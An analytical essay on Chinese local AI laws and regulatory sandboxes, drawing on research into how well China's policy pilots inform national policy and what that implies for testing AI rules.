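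A company might build an AI agent that negotiates rents for tenants before anyone knows whether it is low-risk, so Article 44 would not clearly cover it. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts address such cases. Liaowang reports that both would allow limited trials of highly innovative technologies whose risks are uncertain. Officials might let the agent serve a few hundred tenants in one district and watch for bad contracts before deciding which rules it needs. This is a regulatory sandbox, a limited setting in which a company can try a product under supervision before ordinary rules apply in full.

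The purpose of the trials has changed. In Shenzhen a company had to show that its product was low-risk before the trial, whereas in Nanjing and Hangzhou the trial would help officials find out how risky the product is. Shenzhen's Article 44 preceded the newer clauses but may not be their source. Other localities knew it well and may have drawn on it, but Liaowang describes the clauses as turning existing local sandbox practice into law, and China's central bank had been running sandboxes for financial technology since 2019.

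National law also limits what a city can test. A Hangzhou sandbox could not exempt a chatbot from the CAC's security assessment, because a local law must not conflict with national rules. City trials are most useful for products that national rules do not yet cover.

### What only a national law can settle

Cities lack the power to settle several of the most important questions. The legal experts and local legislators whom Liaowang interviewed wanted national legislation on liability, citizens' rights, cross-regional matters and China's part in international rules. They suggested that the law should first establish that AI is not a legal person and that humans are responsible for it. It could then divide that responsibility among the company that provides a system, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it.

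Local laws are not enough to govern liability for AI, because a single case can involve several cities. For example, a hospital in Wuxi might use a diagnostic model from a Hangzhou company and harm a patient who lives in Shanghai. If each city had its own rule on who pays, the patient's compensation could depend on which city's rule a court applied. China's Legislation Law avoids this by reserving the basic rules of civil law for the national legislature.

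Copyright raises a similar problem. According to Huang, Hangzhou's draft proposes moderately widening the fair use of copyrighted works as training data. Although the city can tell its own officials to be lenient, it cannot change the national Copyright Law, so an author elsewhere could still sue.

China had no comprehensive AI law when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, spoke about one on 3 November 2026. Wang said that the government would summarise China's experience in governing AI and speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. It would also improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The summary would be an obvious way for local trials to influence the law, but Wang mentioned neither the local laws nor a date for a national draft in the remarks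 that Caixin reported.

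## What the centre learns from pilots, and what follows for AI rules

Lessons from local pilots can improve a national AI law only if the pilots gave reliable results. The best evidence on how much Beijing learns from pilots comes from other policy fields. For *Policy Experimentation in China*, the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started. By their count, 53.9 per cent became national policies. They conclude that trials tend to make policies look more effective than they are, and that the central government only partly corrects for this. These figures come from the 2021 working paper, as the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in July 2025 keeps the conclusions but gives no figures.

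### Richer places, extra effort and luck

A trial shows how a policy would work across the country only if the trial sites resemble the country. The NDRC, in its own guidance, calls a balanced distribution of sites the most important criterion for choosing them. To test whether ministries followed it, Wang and Yang compared GDP per person at the sites, in the year before each experiment, with GDP per person in places that did not take part. The sites were richer on average in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, compared with the roughly half expected if sites were chosen at random. The gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of the experiments, whereas random selection would produce a gap that large in about 10 per cent.

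Suppose a policy brings 10 units of benefit to a rich place and 2 to a poor one. If 80 per cent of the pilot sites are rich, the average benefit in the pilots is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If only 30 per cent of the country is rich, the national average will be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The pilots make the policy look almost twice as good as it would be nationally, even though every site has reported its results honestly.

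A real reform of county finances followed this pattern. It let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing city governments, and more than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013. The first to join were mostly rich. Wang and Yang estimate that richer counties gained from the reform while poorer ones did worse, and that the net effect nationwide would have been zero. The central government later brought in poorer counties and eventually decided not to extend the reform nationwide, though Wang and Yang do not show that the poorer counties' results were the reason. If the trial had stopped after two years, officials would have seen mainly the gains.

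Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards rich places to patronage and career incentives. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more experiments. City leaders with good promotion prospects also joined more experiments, and taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion. Rich places also have more capable governments, which a complicated trial may need, but this explains less of the bias. If it were the main reason, the bias should be larger in experiments that involve several ministries, and it was slightly smaller. Wang and Yang also found that places with recent unrest were much less likely to become sites, so a pilot may miss the places where people are most likely to object.

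Local officials work harder on a trial than on an ordinary policy. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant part of its budget by about 5 per cent, and by more where leaders had stronger career incentives. When the policies went national, places that had not hosted trials did not increase their spending in the same way.

The central government could in principle allow for all this. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for events that improved a site's results but were unrelated to the policy. One was a windfall from land sales, which they predicted from a county's terrain and national interest rates. If a site's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Another was a change of local leader during a trial. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger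 than the old one's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. If the government had fully allowed for such influences, neither event should have affected its decision. The effects are modest, however, and Beijing still let nearly half of the experiments lapse.

The gap between trial and roll-out was much larger. The estimated effect of a policy on economic growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than at the pilot sites. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth during the trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. The 74 per cent figure is a rough average and covers only growth, so it does not apply directly to a rule on privacy or safety.

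### More direction from Beijing since 2013

Wang and Yang's data leave out local ideas that never reached a central ministry. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, searched 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports and traced 115,679 policies that cities carried out between 2004 and 2020. Local governments started 82 per cent of them, and the central government later took up about a quarter of those, either as national policies or as pilots.

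On average, 5.7 years passed between a policy's first local appearance and the central government's involvement. Wang and Yang had earlier put the usual delay for promising local trials at a year or two. Even that is a long time in AI, because a chatbot company may release several new models before the central government takes up a local trial.

Cities took more of their policies from the centre after Xi took office. Policies that the central government had started or promoted made up about 30 per cent of a typical city's policies before 2013 and 42 per cent by 2020. A typical central policy reached about ten cities within three years before 2013, and nearly three times as many afterwards. Local documents also followed the wording of central ones about twice as closely as before.

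Luo and colleagues think that changes in how officials are promoted were the main cause. They scored city leaders on how early they adopted policies that later spread widely, with separate scores for local and central policies. Before 2013, a leader whose score for local policies was one standard deviation higher was 8.2 per cent more likely to win promotion. After 2013 this advantage disappeared, and leaders who adopted central policies early gained a similar one of 7.8 per cent. These are correlations, and they accept that changes in the economy may also have played a part. Their results seem to conflict with Heffer and Schubert's view that officials now have a duty to experiment, but an official can meet both demands by running a pilot whose content comes from Beijing.

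More central direction had a drawback, at least in industrial policy. In a summary of the study, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report that industrial policies from the centre fitted local supply chains and investment patterns 18 to 22 per cent less well than local ones. One result was wind farms in provinces with little wind. This is a reason to let cities choose which AI industries to support. It is a weaker reason to let each city write its own safety rules, because a false medical answer from a chatbot does the same harm in Gansu as in Guangdong.

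### When a sector is complex and its goals are unclear

Better site selection would not remove every problem. The political scientist John Yasuda argues in *Explaining Policy Failure in China* that pilots work badly in sectors that are complex or ambiguous. He calls a sector complex if a change in one part affects others, and ambiguous if officials cannot set clear goals because the things they value conflict. He drew on more than 200 interviews with regulators and businesses in aviation, finance and food safety, conducted between 2013 and 2019.

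A trial to reduce flight delays shows that a pilot can look successful when each site measures only its own results, even if it causes problems elsewhere. In 2013, eight airports began letting planes take off without knowing whether a runway would be free at their destination. Departures became more punctual, but as more airports joined, planes circled for hours waiting to land.

The stock market is an example of an ambiguous pilot. Regulators wanted a market for young technology companies but disagreed about how far the state should control it. The board they opened in Shenzhen in 2009 relaxed the profit requirements for companies but kept state approval for each listing. Within three years, more than 300 companies were waiting to list. Regulators had combined the two approaches without deciding what they were testing, so they could not tell whether state approval had been too cautious or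 the looser requirements had let in weak companies. In 2012 they tried another mix of rules, and that project also failed.

Local food safety standards came into conflict once markets had merged. After inspectors found carcinogens in farmed turbot from Shandong in 2006, Shanghai judged that Shandong's model fish farms did not meet Shanghai's standard and closed its market to them. Beijing, Tianjin and Guangdong did the same. The central government did not step in to settle what counted as safe fish, and the dispute nearly destroyed Shandong's turbot industry.

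Yasuda built his theory from these three sectors, which he chose partly because they were complex and ambiguous, so they illustrate the theory better than they test it. The central government can still learn to regulate complex technologies. *Policy Learning in Governing Complex Technologies* describes how it gradually became better at regulating stem cell therapy, though this took nearly 30 years.

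Generative AI seems to have both of Yasuda's features. One company may train a model, another may build it into an app, and a hospital or school may then use the app in a way neither expected. The government also wants AI companies to grow quickly, but it wants tight control over what their products generate. A trial that relaxed some controls and kept others could leave regulators as puzzled as the stock market trials did, unless they decided beforehand which change they were testing and what would count as failure.

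### Do lessons from technology cities transfer?

None of these studies examines AI pilots, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The bias towards rich places is probably at least as strong in AI pilots. MOST wrote a preference for richer sites into the entry rules for its pilot zones, whereas Wang and Yang usually had to infer such a preference from the data. Wang and Yang also found that sites were less representative when local governments could volunteer than when the centre assigned them, and cities had to apply to become MOST zones.

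How much it matters whether pilot sites are typical of China depends on whom a rule applies to. If the rule covers how developers document their training data, a trial in Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou may be quite informative, because many AI developers are in those cities and few are in the average Chinese county.

Rules for organisations that use AI are harder to test in a local pilot, because these organisations differ in staff and expertise. Suppose a national law required every hospital to have a doctor check an AI system's diagnoses. A large hospital in Shanghai could assign specialists and keep good records, while the doctors at a county hospital with two radiologists might approve every result without checking it. A pilot in Shanghai would show that the rule can work, but would give little idea of how often it would work elsewhere. The same problem applies to rules requiring ethics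 committees, which need people who understand both the technology and its risks.

### Learning or copying?

If ten provinces adopt the same clause on AI, each may have judged independently that it works, or nine may have copied the first. Research on earlier policies suggests that both learning and copying occur. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) finds that learning and suitability to local conditions both helped county-level reforms to spread between 1976 and 2005. Luo and colleagues likewise found that cities with similar incomes had more similar policies, as one would expect if officials looked for methods that had worked in places like their own.

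But they also found that the spread of a local policy slowed by 41.6 per cent once the leader of the city that started it left office. The policy itself had not changed, so its spread had apparently depended on a leader who wanted the credit and was promoting it. Cities whose leaders were competing for similar promotions also had slightly fewer policies in common, which suggests that officials sometimes passed over a useful idea because a rival had thought of it.

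Jiangsu's borrowing from Shenzhen's AI law shows that its drafters had read the law, but not that they had studied its results. Drafters who had learned from the results might drop a clause that had worked badly, or cite figures from Shenzhen in their explanation. For example, a province that had learned from Shenzhen's review of its own law might require departments to report which of their published scenarios had led to a working system.

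Copying is still useful. If provinces define an AI company in the same way, a business that operates in several of them has fewer rules to learn. But people drafting a national law should not treat the number of places that have adopted a measure as evidence that it works.

### Testing a rule for a car and a rule for a chatbot

A local trial can measure the effect of a rule if the rule applies in one place, its main consequences stay there and other places provide a comparison. Rules for self-driving cars nearly meet these conditions. One city can require a remote safety officer for every three cars and another can require one for every ten, and both can count crashes and blocked junctions per million kilometres. The comparison is imperfect because the cities differ in traffic and weather, but most failures happen on roads where the local police can record them.

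Suppose Hangzhou wants to test a rule meant to reduce emotional dependence by requiring chatbots to remind users to take a break after an hour. If the rule applies to companies based in Hangzhou, they will probably change the product for everyone, leaving no comparison group. If it applies only to users in Hangzhou, the companies must work out where each person is, and some users will switch to a service that does not follow the rule. If the city is small, a company may also find it cheaper to withdraw than to build a separate version.

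AI can also cause harm outside the city where it is used. Someone in one city can use an image generator to make a fake video of a person in another, and viewers across the country may see it. The first city's complaint figures would not include most of the damage, much as the airports' departure figures did not include the planes circling elsewhere.

The central government could test some chatbot rules by comparing groups of users instead of cities. With the CAC's permission, a company could show break reminders to a randomly chosen half of its users nationwide and compare how long the two groups spent on the service, how many complained and how many sought help. Companies already test new features this way. Random assignment would also remove the bias towards rich places, at least among people who use the service. The method would not suit every rule, since regulators could hardly leave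 half of the users unprotected against a serious known danger. It also would not measure effects on people who never use the service.

How well a city can test an AI rule depends more on how the AI is used than on the kind of model. The model behind a nationwide chatbot may also help a court clerk in Suzhou or sort patients in a Wuxi hospital. Local officials can observe those uses because they happen in a particular place. Cities are therefore better placed to test duties on organisations that use AI than duties on companies that supply it nationwide.

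### What pilots do besides measuring

Defenders can reply that pilots were never meant only for measurement. MIIT's ethics pilot may give reviewers practice, as the bankruptcy trials did for managers and officials. A committee that has argued over three difficult cases will probably handle the fourth better, even if nobody can say whether the first three decisions made people safer. Wang and Yang themselves write that experiments can ease reform and prevent policy disasters. They compare good trials with biased ones and do not examine whether China would have done better without any.

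Pilots can also win support for a policy. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) points out that most research focuses on relations between central and local government and neglects the public's role, especially when a policy may be controversial. People who distrust driverless taxis may change their minds after seeing them on the streets for a year, and companies that fear a new review procedure may find that it takes only a week.

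Training and winning support can justify holding pilots, but they don't make the results trustworthy. Training benefits only the places that take part, which are usually the rich cities that need it least. A ministry trying to win support also has a motive to choose sites where the policy will look good. The centre then learns less from failures than it should. According to Wang and Yang, the government explicitly cancels few failed experiments and usually just stops expanding them.

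A ministry could use pilots both to build experience and to measure effects if it kept the two apart. MIIT, for instance, could train reviewers in any city that volunteers, so that those cities gain experience, and draw lots among the rest to decide which start ethics reviews this year and which next year. It could give the chosen cities no more money than it would give every city later, fix the measures of success in advance, and publish the results from cities where the reviews went badly. Drafters of a national law would then learn much more about what the reviews achieve by comparing early and late starters.
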